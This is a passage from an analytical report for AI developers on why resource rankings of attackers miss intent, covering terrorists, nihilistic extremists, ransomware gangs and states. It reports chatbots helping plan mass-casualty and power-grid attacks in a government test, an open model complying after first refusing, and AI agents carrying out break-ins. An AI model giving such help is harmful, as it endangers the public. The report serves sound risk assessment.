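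This is close to the error of 1973. In both cases, a low estimate of the enemy's capability and confidence in deterrence made a stated wish to attack look like mere talk. According to Kam, leaders who believe in their own military superiority tend to believe that it deters the enemy. A quiet border seems to confirm this, but it is also quiet while the enemy prepares to attack.

### Why famous failures are a poor sample

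These five cases can show how analysts fail, but not how often intelligence services are wrong about something important, because people remember the cases for their errors. Kam's eleven attacks have the same limitation, since he chose attacks that surprised the victim.

Calculating an accuracy rate requires four counts: attacks that analysts predicted, attacks they missed, false alarms, and quiet periods they correctly predicted. A list of disasters includes only the missed attacks. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, notes that successful warnings may go unnoticed even inside the government. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm, because a defender who mobilises in time may persuade the attacker to call off the attack. The Canadian study is much better evidence of accuracy than a list of disasters because it includes all four counts.

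Analysts can have a high overall accuracy rate and still miss the most important events. Suppose an intelligence service watches twenty hostile countries for ten years, and one of them launches a surprise attack in one of those years. An analyst who predicts peace for every country every year is right 199 times out of 200, or 99.5% of the time, but misses the attack. Militaries came to plan around capability because of misses like this.

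Kam recommends that services issue warnings at a lower level of certainty. This would catch more attacks but also cause more false alarms, which are expensive and may make leaders ignore the next warning.

### Small groups and lone attackers

Nearly all of this evidence is about governments and, in the case of Hamas, an organisation that ran a territory. Such actors leave a lot of traces because they have to call up soldiers, move equipment and give orders through a chain of people. Their rivals have also spent decades learning what their normal activity looks like.

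A handful of people can plan an attack in one room, and a lone attacker need not tell anyone. Many lone attackers do tell someone, such as a relative or other users of an online forum, but that person has to take the threat seriously and report it. Investigators then have to distinguish the few people who intend to act from the many who say violent things and never do. Past behaviour is also less useful because a lone attacker may have no history of violence, and analysts have no military forces to count.

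The problem is much worse when the intent is rare. Suppose, generously, that a service could classify small groups as accurately as the Canadians classified events, spotting 94% of those that want mass death and clearing 94% of those that don't. If one group in a thousand wants mass death, then out of 100,000 groups the service would correctly flag 94 and miss 6. It would also flag 5,994 harmless groups, so only about one in 65 flagged groups would actually want mass death. An investigator could use the list as a starting point, but being on it would not establish a group's intent.

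### How much accuracy to claim

Good analysts seem able to forecast most developments in closely watched states up to about a year ahead, including many that depend on what governments want. No study has measured the accuracy of their judgements of intent alone. Those judgements are probably most reliable when a state carries on as before and least reliable when a leader takes a risk that looks foolish from outside. A developer can use an official judgement that a state is holding back, provided it also considers what would happen if the judgement were wrong.

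When the authorities already know of an organised group, analysts usually have enough evidence to tell what sort of harm it favours. They are much less certain whether and when it will attack. No comparable set of scored forecasts exists for such groups, and in 2023 one of the most closely watched groups in the world fooled an intelligence service that had a copy of its attack plan.

Analysts cannot claim any accuracy for unidentified individuals and small groups, because no one has made an estimate of their intent that could be checked. A developer can only use the average intent of similar people, and an average based on past plots will be too low if some people who wanted to kill on a large scale never found the means to try.

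## What do resource rankings miss about groups that want mass death?

Killing on a huge scale would be bad strategy for most terrorist groups. Brian Jenkins, who led terrorism research at RAND, told a 1975 meeting in Los Alamos that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead," according to the Los Angeles Times (2008). He thought of terrorism as theatre. An attack wins attention for a cause and makes a small group look stronger than it is, and a few deaths can do that as well as thousands. Some bombers of the period phoned ahead to warn people, and suicide missions were rare.

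Ten years later, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported Jenkins's view that few terrorist groups would get closer to their goals by using a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon to kill on a large scale. That view has held up only in part. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people in front of an enormous audience, and al-Qaeda evidently wanted both the deaths and the attention. But the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that even very violent political movements need most of humanity to stay alive. Human extinction would have defeated the Irish Republican Army's aims in Northern Ireland, and it would defeat the Islamic State's aim of ruling the Middle East.

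RAND's scale puts well-resourced terrorist organisations on the same level whether they phone in warnings or hope to kill a whole city.

### Beliefs that remove the limit

Two terrorism researchers, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, looked for beliefs that could lead a group to seek human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. They found three plausible ones:

| Belief | Reason for mass death | Example |
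|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic religion | A corrupt world must end so that a better one can begin | Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 |
| Extreme environmentalism | Humanity is destroying the rest of life | RISE, a group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a chosen few |
| Strong negative utilitarianism | Suffering ends only when everyone is dead | No known group by 2023 |

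Most people who hold such beliefs aren't dangerous. Many apocalyptic believers prepare for the end and leave the destruction to God. Only those who think they must cause it themselves pose a threat. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement thinks the planet would be better off without people but rejects violence and coercion.

Even the violent groups have usually expected somebody to survive. Aum taught that its own followers would, and RISE, a 1970s Chicago group according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, needed a habitable planet. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) argues that anyone who wants total extinction must want everyone else to die and also accept their own death, and finds no notable group that has combined the two. The 39 Heaven's Gate members who died in 1997 killed only themselves.

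These differences affect which weapons a group would want. Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber who hoped to bring down industrial society, would not have wanted a weapon that would destroy all life. But the differences matter less to an AI developer, because a group can be terribly dangerous without wanting extinction. A group that hopes to leave a few thousand chosen survivors would still want a pathogen that killed a hundred million people.

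### The apocalyptic residual

Individuals can want to exterminate humanity without a shared doctrine. Kallenborn and Ackerman think at least a handful of the world's eight billion people almost certainly do, whether from despair, delusion or a private belief system.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves "the apocalyptic residual". He argues that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of belonging to it, so the danger depends on how many people have the means. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a catastrophic attack if able. The chance that at least one of N able people would do so is:

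1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N

If one person in a million wants to attack, the chance that at least one of a thousand able people wants to is about 0.1%. With a million able people the chance is 63%, and with ten million it is nearly certain. A technology that spreads the means widely therefore creates a threat even if nobody's intentions change.

Bostrom adds that a more destructive attack can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. He imagines a team of five semi-skilled people working for a year. If they could build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if they could make a germ that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. Zhang's grid would put this team near the bottom for organisational capacity but at the top for time.

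The argument depends heavily on the share of people who would attack, which Bostrom calls "small but appreciable" without estimating it. If it were one in ten billion, the chance of an attack from a million people capable of one would be only 0.01%. The share can also change. The astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes reducing it through deradicalisation, though a company about to publish a model can hardly count on that.

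Kallenborn and Ackerman are somewhat reassured that a lone person would struggle to cause a catastrophe on this scale. In practice, several people would have to want it, and few ideologies could unite them around that goal. AI could weaken this protection. If a model can do the work of a chemist or programmer, its user no longer has to find one who also wants everyone dead, or risk a recruit going to the police.

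Torres also points out that people could cause a catastrophe by accident. Suppose 500 people had access to a button that would destroy civilisation, and each had a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. The chance that at least one would press it in a decade is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%. A capability–intent matrix would rate all 500 as harmless, so a developer using one would need to assess accidents separately.

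### Nihilistic violent extremism

In 2025 the FBI began using the label "nihilistic violent extremism" for some people who want destruction. An agent used it in a warrant to search the devices of a Wisconsin 17-year-old accused of killing his parents as part of a plot to assassinate President Trump, according to the newsletter Court Watch. In *Statement of Kash Patel* (2026), the FBI's director told senators that such extremists pursue political, social or religious goals that come mainly from "a hatred of society at large and a desire to bring about its collapse". He named them, together with anarchist extremists, as the greatest domestic extremist threat and said that the number of new cases was rising.

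The label covers a lot of people. In September 2025 Patel told senators that the FBI had 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations and that "a large chunk" of them involved nihilistic violent extremism, according to PolitiFact. The Washington Examiner's *FBI sees dramatic rise in 'nihilistic violent extremism' arrests this year* quotes him as saying that more than 300 cases concerned a single online network, 764, and that arrests had risen almost fivefold in a year. But 764 is known mainly for blackmailing children into harming themselves, so these cases aren't evidence that 300 people want to kill on a large scale.

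Analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, think the label mixes up two kinds of attacker. In Just Security's *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*, they argue that truly nihilistic attackers have no political programme and kill out of hatred of humanity or to win status online. The FBI's definition requires a political, social or religious goal, so it misses many of these people and includes ideological attackers such as the Wisconsin teenager, who hoped that killing the president would start a revolution and save the white race.

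Part of the increase may also come from the label being new. Another Just Security article cites a review that found more than two dozen arrests from earlier years that would have fit the label.

The institute's own count is more useful for judging who wants to kill. It linked at least eight incidents of mass violence in the United States in 2024 to nihilistic subcultures, and found that they caused twice as many deaths as attacks by ideological extremists. One such subculture is an online community that glorifies mass killers. Its members partly fit Jenkins's rule, because an attacker who wants fame needs an audience. But this audience admires killing, so the attacker has no need to hold back to keep its support. *DOJ attacks mass murder fandom culture behind school shooting* (Crozier, 2026) reports that federal prosecutors in Washington state are testing whether the law can punish people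 who encourage mass shootings online.

### What attackers have got from AI

The best-documented case is the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on May 17, 2025. The attack killed the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injured others. He believed that nobody should be born without consenting to it and that not existing is best, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* (2025). His view is close to negative utilitarianism, which Kallenborn and Ackerman had not found in any known group two years earlier. The FBI called the attack nihilistic, but the institute's analysts disagree because Bartkus thought he was preventing suffering.

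Records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus used it to research explosives nearly four months before the attack. When prosecutors announced the case, they did not claim that he needed the application to find this information. They did allege that another man who shared his views supplied large amounts of chemicals and stayed with him for two weeks, during which the two ran experiments.

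Other official accounts give less detail. Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that the teenager had used AI to plan it. ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from a counterterrorism research centre, notes that many details of the case are still secret. AP's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) links AI chats to a mass shooting in Canada. Such a link could mean that a chatbot helped plan the attack or encouraged the attacker, or only that the attacker had talked to it.

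By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks extremists' use of technology, had recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant, and it links them to more than 70 deaths. The tally is good evidence that violent people are interested in these tools, but it doesn't show how many of the deaths would have happened without AI. Sceptics note that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. This is a fair argument against expecting exotic weapons, but chatbots also have those qualities.

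Meyer (2026) reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* that staff of the US Government Accountability Office posed as ordinary users and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the power grid. All four chatbots helped. This shows that safeguards can fail even under closed access, but not that the plans would have worked.

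Developers test much less for this kind of help than for help with biology or hacking. American agreements for government testing before release cover hacking and biological and chemical weapons, but in mid-2026 there appeared to be no plan to systematically measure how models respond to people planning other kinds of terrorism. In a Tech Against Terrorism pilot on 27 models, about a third of nearly 2,500 answers gave real help towards making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, beyond what an ordinary search would find. The pilot covered only 26 of 152 kinds of misuse and asked each question once, so a persistent user might get more help.

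### Why a low rank can mislead

Small, violent groups have the most to gain from a capable model relative to what they can already do, which is the usual reason for worrying about them, but other attackers can gain more in absolute terms.

Suppose two attackers each need knowledge, materials and practical skill to carry out an attack. Each attacker's chance of success is the product of their chances of managing each step, assuming they have managed the others. Suppose also that a new model improves only their knowledge, and that a successful attack by either would kill the same number of people. The figures are invented.

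| Attacker | Knowledge | Materials | Practical skill | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small cell, before | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Small cell, with the model | 90% | 20% | 5% | 0.9% |
| State laboratory, before | 95% | 95% | 95% | 85.7% |
| State laboratory, with the model | 99% | 95% | 95% | 89.3% |

The cell becomes nine times as likely to succeed, but the laboratory's chance of success rises more, by 3.6 percentage points compared with the cell's 0.8. A developer that looked only at capability could reasonably worry more about the laboratory.

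Accounting for intent reverses the result. If the cell is certain to attempt the attack and the state has a one in 10,000 chance of ordering it, the model raises the chance of a successful attack by 0.8 percentage points for the cell and 0.00036 percentage points for the state. The cell's increase is more than 2,000 times as large.

Fear of punishment also does little to restrain someone who expects to die. Bartkus died in his own attack. In December 2024, a 15-year-old killed two people at a Wisconsin school and then shot herself. Her manifesto called humanity "filth".

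But the expectation of failure can still deter an attacker who wants a spectacular result. The threat of punishment can also deter accomplices. Bartkus's alleged supplier flew to Europe four days after the bombing, which suggests that he was worried about being caught. An attacker who can get advice from a model needs fewer accomplices who might back out, though the model can't supply the chemicals.

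### Few people, little skill and a lot of talk

People who want mass death are rare, and most of those who say they want it never act. The Finnish environmentalist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself without hesitating if pressing a button would kill millions. In 1989 a radical environmental journal published an appeal for research on a virus that would eliminate only humans. Such statements are poor evidence of intent. But Linkola never had the means to kill millions, so his inaction is equally poor evidence that he didn't mean what he said.

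Torres tries to get around this by asking what past killers would have done with a doomsday button, and concludes that the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would have pushed it. That conclusion is too confident, because they planned to kill hundreds of people at their own school, and wanting everyone on Earth dead goes further. Their plan is still strong evidence that they wanted far more deaths than they caused.

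The two Columbine attackers built large propane bombs that could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria, but the bombs failed and the pair killed thirteen people. Aum, which had vastly greater resources, also killed thirteen in the Tokyo subway. A resource ranking would have been a poor guide to the number of deaths in these two attacks. Both attacks also suggest that people who want to cause mass death often lack the skill to do it.

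We can't tell from past attempts how long this will last. Kallenborn and Ackerman warn that failed attempts may be a biased sample, since a successful attacker might not share the weaknesses of those who failed. Past attackers also had only the tools of their time. If a model had been able to correct their mistakes, the same intent could have produced a different result.

Kallenborn and Ackerman rate the likelihood of terrorists destroying humanity or civilisation as "extremely low" in the near to medium term. They think such an attack would generally require far more expertise and resources than a typical terrorist organisation has, even with a state's backing. This judgement is sensible for extinction, but a developer can't apply it to an attack that kills 10,000 people, which would be much easier. They also wrote in 2023 that AI might lower the barriers considerably.

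The objection about practical skill is the most serious. In the invented example, the model makes the cell nine times as likely to succeed, but the cell still fails more than 99% of the time because it can't get the materials or do the work. Experts disagree about how firmly this objection holds for biology. Some think the threat is overblown because technical obstacles persist. In one study, the US National Academies described the bottlenecks in making and modifying pathogens but accepted that people could overcome most or all of them in time. Kallenborn and Ackerman point to competitions in which teams of undergraduates and high school pupils now do genetic engineering that only experienced laboratory staff could do several years earlier.

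Even a 0.9% chance of success can be serious. If a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.9% raises expected deaths from 100 to 900 for each cell that tries. If the model also helps with practical problems and raises the cell's chance of completing that step from 5% to 10%, expected deaths double to 1,800. A developer can test for that improvement by watching novices use the model in a laboratory to work on a harmless substitute.

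## What do resource rankings miss about criminals who want money?

RAND's scale can put a gang that extorts companies for a living on the same level as a sect that expects to die along with its victims. The gang has to find victims who can pay, cover its costs and stay out of prison, while the sect has none of these worries.

Suppose an attempted attack costs c and has a chance p of ending in a payment R. Suppose it also has a chance q of bringing a punishment that would cost the criminal L. The expected profit is:

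pR − c − qL

If each attempt costs little enough, criminals can make money even when nearly all their attempts fail. In 2008, computer scientists led by Chris Kanich took over part of a network of hijacked computers and measured what a spam campaign for an online pharmacy would earn. About 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases.

The last term gives criminals a reason to avoid spectacular attacks. A gang might value its business at $50 million. If it collects a $5 million ransom with a 1% chance of losing the business, it gains $4.5 million on average. If it collects $20 million from a target so important that the gang has a 50% chance of losing the business, it loses $5 million on average.

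Mass killing earns a criminal gang nothing, so the expected profit is negative however skilled the gang is. The gang could threaten to release a pathogen unless it was paid, but then armies as well as police would be looking for it.

### DarkSide and the Colonial Pipeline

The best-known case of criminals regretting an attack began on May 7, 2021. Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast, shut its pipeline down as a precaution after hackers encrypted its business computers. Drivers rushed to fill up, and petrol stations across the south-east ran dry. Colonial soon paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million.

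The hackers were using ransomware from DarkSide, a gang that supplied it to partners, known as affiliates, for a share of the takings. DarkSide already told its affiliates not to attack hospitals, schools or governments. On May 10 it said its goal was "to make money, and not creating problems for society", and promised to check future targets before affiliates encrypted them. A few days later it told affiliates that it had lost control of its servers and some of its money, and was closing because of American pressure. Two large Russian-language crime forums banned ransomware advertisements the same week. In June the US Department of Justice said it had recovered 63.7 of the bitcoin.

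The statement is weak evidence of restraint because an apology is easy to make. Even the closure may have been an excuse to keep money owed to affiliates. The forum bans are better evidence because the forums' owners gave up business to avoid attention. But DarkSide's restraint came too late to prevent the attack. An affiliate had chosen the target, apparently to DarkSide's regret, and a rating of DarkSide's own intent would have missed the affiliate's choice.

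Later events showed that this restraint was conditional. The FBI linked many of the developers and money launderers behind another gang, ALPHV, to DarkSide. In December 2023 the FBI seized ALPHV's websites, and the gang's administrator responded by telling affiliates they could now attack hospitals. American agencies reported that health care then became the sector ALPHV hit most often. In February 2024 an affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which handles payments for much of the American health system, and the company paid a $22 million ransom.

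The formula helps explain the change. Fear of punishment protects hospitals only if attacking one makes punishment more likely or more severe. Once a gang expects the police to come after it whatever it does, qL is about the same for every target, and the gang may as well choose the victims most desperate to pay.

### Counting skilled gangs as potential mass killers

A developer that ranks attackers by resources can easily overstate the danger from gangs. Suppose a model would let any group at a certain level of skill carry out a mass-casualty attack, and 95 of the 100 groups at that level want only money. A developer that counted all 100 as potential mass killers would have a number 20 times too high, though the other five may still be reason enough to withhold the model.

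A better AI model probably won't change what most gangs want. In its 2026 annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change hostile actors' goals but highly likely to make those actors faster and more efficient. This is a forecast, but it fits the gangs' incentives, because a gang that can break into twice as many companies has more to lose from an attack that provokes a military response.

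### Many amateurs, one low rank

Resource rankings also make it easy to underestimate unskilled criminals, because a tier describes a single attacker and not how many attackers belong to it. The table uses invented figures to compare ten elite gangs with 10,000 amateurs, before and after both get AI agents that can carry out attacks.

| Attackers | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Total loss |
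|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 elite gangs, before | 20 | 50% | $5 million | $500 million |
| 10 elite gangs, with agents | 30 | 50% | $5 million | $750 million |
| 10,000 amateurs, before | 50 | 0.1% | $20,000 | $10 million |
| 10,000 amateurs, with agents | 1,000 | 0.5% | $20,000 | $1 billion |

Together, the amateurs go from causing a fiftieth as much damage as the gangs to causing more, yet each one still fails 99.5% of the time and would still rank near the bottom. The real total would be lower because many amateurs would attack the same badly protected companies.

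Criminals already take a great deal of money without sophisticated hacking. In 2024, the FBI recorded about $2.8 billion in reported losses from business email compromise, in which criminals trick staff into sending money to the wrong account, and about $12 million from ransomware. The ransomware figure is far too low, since it leaves out lost business and many victims never report what they paid.

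Adding intent fixes only part of this problem. A capability–intent matrix would show that the amateurs want money, but like a resource ranking, it rates attackers one at a time, so a developer would still have to estimate how many there are. The number is probably large because greed is common.

De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, argues that published weights let people with basic technical knowledge carry out attacks they otherwise couldn't, and let criminal groups do more with lower overheads. The main evidence given is that the open model DeepSeek-R1 scored more than 90% on a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge, which does not show that an amateur could use it to steal money. By autumn 2026, there was more direct evidence.

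### Japan's breach reports

The clearest figures on the rise in attacks come from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) cites the country's privacy regulator, which received 2,094 reports between April 1 and October 16, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. Of the 2,094, 830 came in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold.

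These figures count reports, and one attack can produce many. On November 13 hackers got into a marketing service run by the company Plaid, and about 2,200 of its customers suffered breaches, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). The number of attacks may therefore have risen much less than the number of reports. Some October reports may also concern earlier break-ins that companies had only just found. But the regulator's figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total could be higher.

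The total of 260 million people affected also counts people more than once if several breaches affected them. Of the 830 October incidents, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people each, while four affected more than 10 million each. These figures don't measure how skilled the attackers were or what they wanted.

The count of breaches also doesn't show how many involved AI. Nippon.com says only that many "are thought" to have involved AI tools. The timing is consistent with that, since other countries reported more AI-assisted attacks that autumn, but the count can't separate the effect of AI from that of a few badly protected suppliers.

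### British and American warnings

The NCSC has better evidence that attackers are using AI but hasn't published a count. On September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

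Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, explains that the attackers were using security-testing software that lets an AI model look for weaknesses and exploit them largely by itself. They combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to a developer's service. The resellers matter for a release decision because keeping a model's weights private doesn't keep all criminals away from it, though the developer can at least close the accounts it finds.

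Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC also said none of the weaknesses were new and the agents' tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability". In the same post, the NCSC said the software produced "an uplift in capability". These statements are consistent if the improvement is mostly in speed, cost and persistence. An attacker who can use the same methods against a thousand companies instead of ten is much more dangerous, but might not look more sophisticated to someone assigning tiers.

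The FBI has tracked one of these programs, ARTEX, in more detail. A user gives it a goal in plain language and connects it to an AI model, which then carries out most of the attack. According to the FBI's November alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), people with minimal technical expertise can use ARTEX to attack many targets at once. Some break-ins took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. In one campaign, which the FBI describes as financially motivated, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

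By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Some of these installations may belong to legitimate security testers, and the count misses any hidden behind firewalls. ARTEX's developer removed the program from the code-sharing site GitHub in October, but copies kept spreading, much as copies of a model's weights would.

The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated on the panels that attackers controlled, because the models were cheap, fairly capable and had no obvious safeguards against requests presented as security testing. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but ARTEX can also use models over the internet. So the finding shows which models criminals like, but not how many of them needed the weights.

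On December 5 the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to automated attacks in general. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that campaigns had hit government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October. The FBI did not identify the people responsible. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools but gave no figure. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, notes that the FBI listed 102 internet addresses tied to the activity but named no victims.

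A gang that wants to avoid the police is unlikely to choose to attack them. Attacks on police may come from states, or from criminals who don't care about police attention. They may also come from criminals who never chose the target, because an AI agent told to look for weaknesses will find them in a police department as readily as in a shop. DarkSide promised to check each of its affiliates' targets, but a criminal who lets software attack whatever it finds makes no such check.

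### What developers have seen

Developers can see how criminals use their services, so their reports are better evidence of what AI did. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. The model helped with the break-ins, sorted the stolen data and suggested how much to demand. This suggests one person with a capable model can run an operation that would once have needed a team.

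Such reports cover only misuse that the developer noticed, and it is hard to assign attackers to a tier from them. Anthropic gave the maximum risk score of 100 to an espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025, although the attackers used about as many techniques as other attackers it rated medium-risk. They stood out for how they used an agent to link the stages of the attack. A skill ranking that counted techniques would have placed them too low.

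No developer can write a report like this about people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. The alternative is to measure what open models can do and what they cost.

### Open models are months behind and much cheaper

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cyber capabilities of open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The two leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

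One of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, including Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten runs. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a weaker closed model that was also seven months older.

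The open models were much cheaper. The last column below shows how many runs a criminal could pay for with one $50,000 ransom, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Model | Weights | Cost of one network attack run | Runs covered by $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | Closed | About $85 | About 590 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | About $46 | About 1,090 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 | About 42,000 |

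A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro also achieved less, so the fairest comparison uses the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those tasks, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A criminal who succeeds once in ten thousand attempts can't make a living if each attempt costs $85, but might if each costs $1.19.

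These results don't show that the models could rob a real company 20 computers at a time. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the attack started at the point of first access. The costs are based on advertised prices, and criminals also have to launder money and negotiate with victims. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, and their safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks but complied when asked again.

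The lag may have grown since then. AISI warned that open models might not soon match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart later tested the open model Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network by December.

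For most criminals, though, the lag matters less than it sounds. The attacks the NCSC described exploit known weaknesses, and Johnson quotes an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike saying that older models with weak safeguards worked "well enough" for many attackers. A spy needs the best model available to break into a well-defended ministry, but a thief can use an older one on companies that are a year behind on updates.

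### Hospitals

Profit-driven criminals attack hospitals, which complicates the claim that they avoid catastrophe. Some attackers have backed down. In 2020 hackers encrypted the servers of Düsseldorf's university hospital, apparently while trying to attack the university, and handed over the decryption key when police explained the mistake. A week after the Colonial attack, a gang called Conti crippled Ireland's health service. It then gave the service a free decryption key but still threatened to publish patients' data.

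Others have carried on regardless. In June 2024 a gang attacked Synnovis, which ran blood tests for London hospitals. NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated* calls the attack financially motivated. One of the hospital trusts later said that a long wait for a blood test because of the attack had contributed to a patient's death. In the earlier Düsseldorf case, a woman died after an ambulance took her to a more distant hospital, but prosecutors couldn't establish that the delay killed her.

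Single cases like these are hard to judge because the patients were already very ill. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay instead compared patients who were in American hospitals when ransomware struck with similar patients at other times and in other hospitals. In 2023 they estimated that from 2016 to 2021 the attacks killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. The true total would be higher, since the estimate leaves out everyone with other insurance.

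Some gangs will accept a few deaths to make money, which is appalling but far from wanting to kill thousands. A matrix with a single entry for intent would have trouble showing both facts. A developer could instead use one column for the harm a gang wants to cause and another for the harm it will tolerate.

AI could increase the second kind. Johnson describes an attack in which a hacker picked a health care organisation in Argentina and told an AI agent to find a way in, with hardly any further instructions. The agent found and exploited a weakness in 90 minutes. If hospitals are among the worst-defended organisations that can still pay, low-effort attacks will reach more of them even if attackers become no more cruel.

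### Malware that gets out of control

In May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking each one and demanding at least $300. It disrupted Britain's health service, and hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The attackers collected only around $140,000, partly because victims learned that paying didn't reliably unlock their files. A security researcher stopped most of the spread by registering a web address that the program checked before running.

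WannaCry demanded money but did harm far out of proportion to what it earned. Britain and the United States blamed North Korea for it, so it isn't a clean example of an attack by an ordinary gang. But it shows why criminals have mostly preferred to control their ransomware by hand. A program that spreads by itself can't pick victims who are able to pay, and it attracts the attention of many governments at once.

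This gives a gang a reason not to release such a program on purpose, but it doesn't protect against mistakes. Automated agents make mistakes more likely because they can follow connections from one organisation to the next. In one attack using ARTEX, the intruders got into a cloud backup service and tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 of its customers. A rating of intent doesn't account for this risk or for other accidents.

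### Gangs that work for governments

Some criminals also have customers or patrons who want something other than money. In 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency said that Russian intelligence services had given the gang Evil Corp tasks including attacks and espionage against NATO countries. Conversely, North Korea's hackers work for a state but steal to raise revenue for it. Both criminals and state-sponsored groups have used ARTEX, so an attacker's choice of tool may not distinguish one from the other.

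A gang has less reason to avoid trouble when a government protects it. In the formula, protection lowers q, the chance of punishment, and a fee from the government raises R. An attack on a power station that would be bad business for an independent gang could then be worth doing. How far governments restrain themselves is a different question, but The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) says that the NCSC now traces most nationally significant attacks in Britain to hostile governments rather than criminals.

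Criminals also sell to each other. Some specialise in breaking into networks and auctioning the access, often without knowing what the buyer plans to do. If a new model makes these sellers more productive, it also makes everyone who can afford their prices more capable, including buyers who want to cause a disaster. A developer rating such a seller should therefore consider the likely customers' intent as well as the seller's.

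## What do resource rankings miss about states that hold back?

States top every capability ranking but rarely use their worst weapons. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but no government has used one in war since 1945. RAND's top tier is based on what such governments can spend and build, so a government stays in it even when it decides not to attack.

Iraq under Saddam Hussein shows how much a state's restraint can depend on who the victim is. In the 1980s its army used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians, who had little ability to retaliate in kind. In 1991 it had chemical weapons and bombs filled with biological agents, but used neither against the American-led forces that drove it out of Kuwait. The American secretary of state had warned Iraq's foreign minister of severe consequences. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since constant air attacks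 also made the weapons hard to use. But Iraq's arsenal hadn't shrunk since the 1980s, so a rating based only on its weapons would not have reflected its restraint in 1991.

### A simple rule

A simple model of deterrence says that a state attacks only if:

B > p × C

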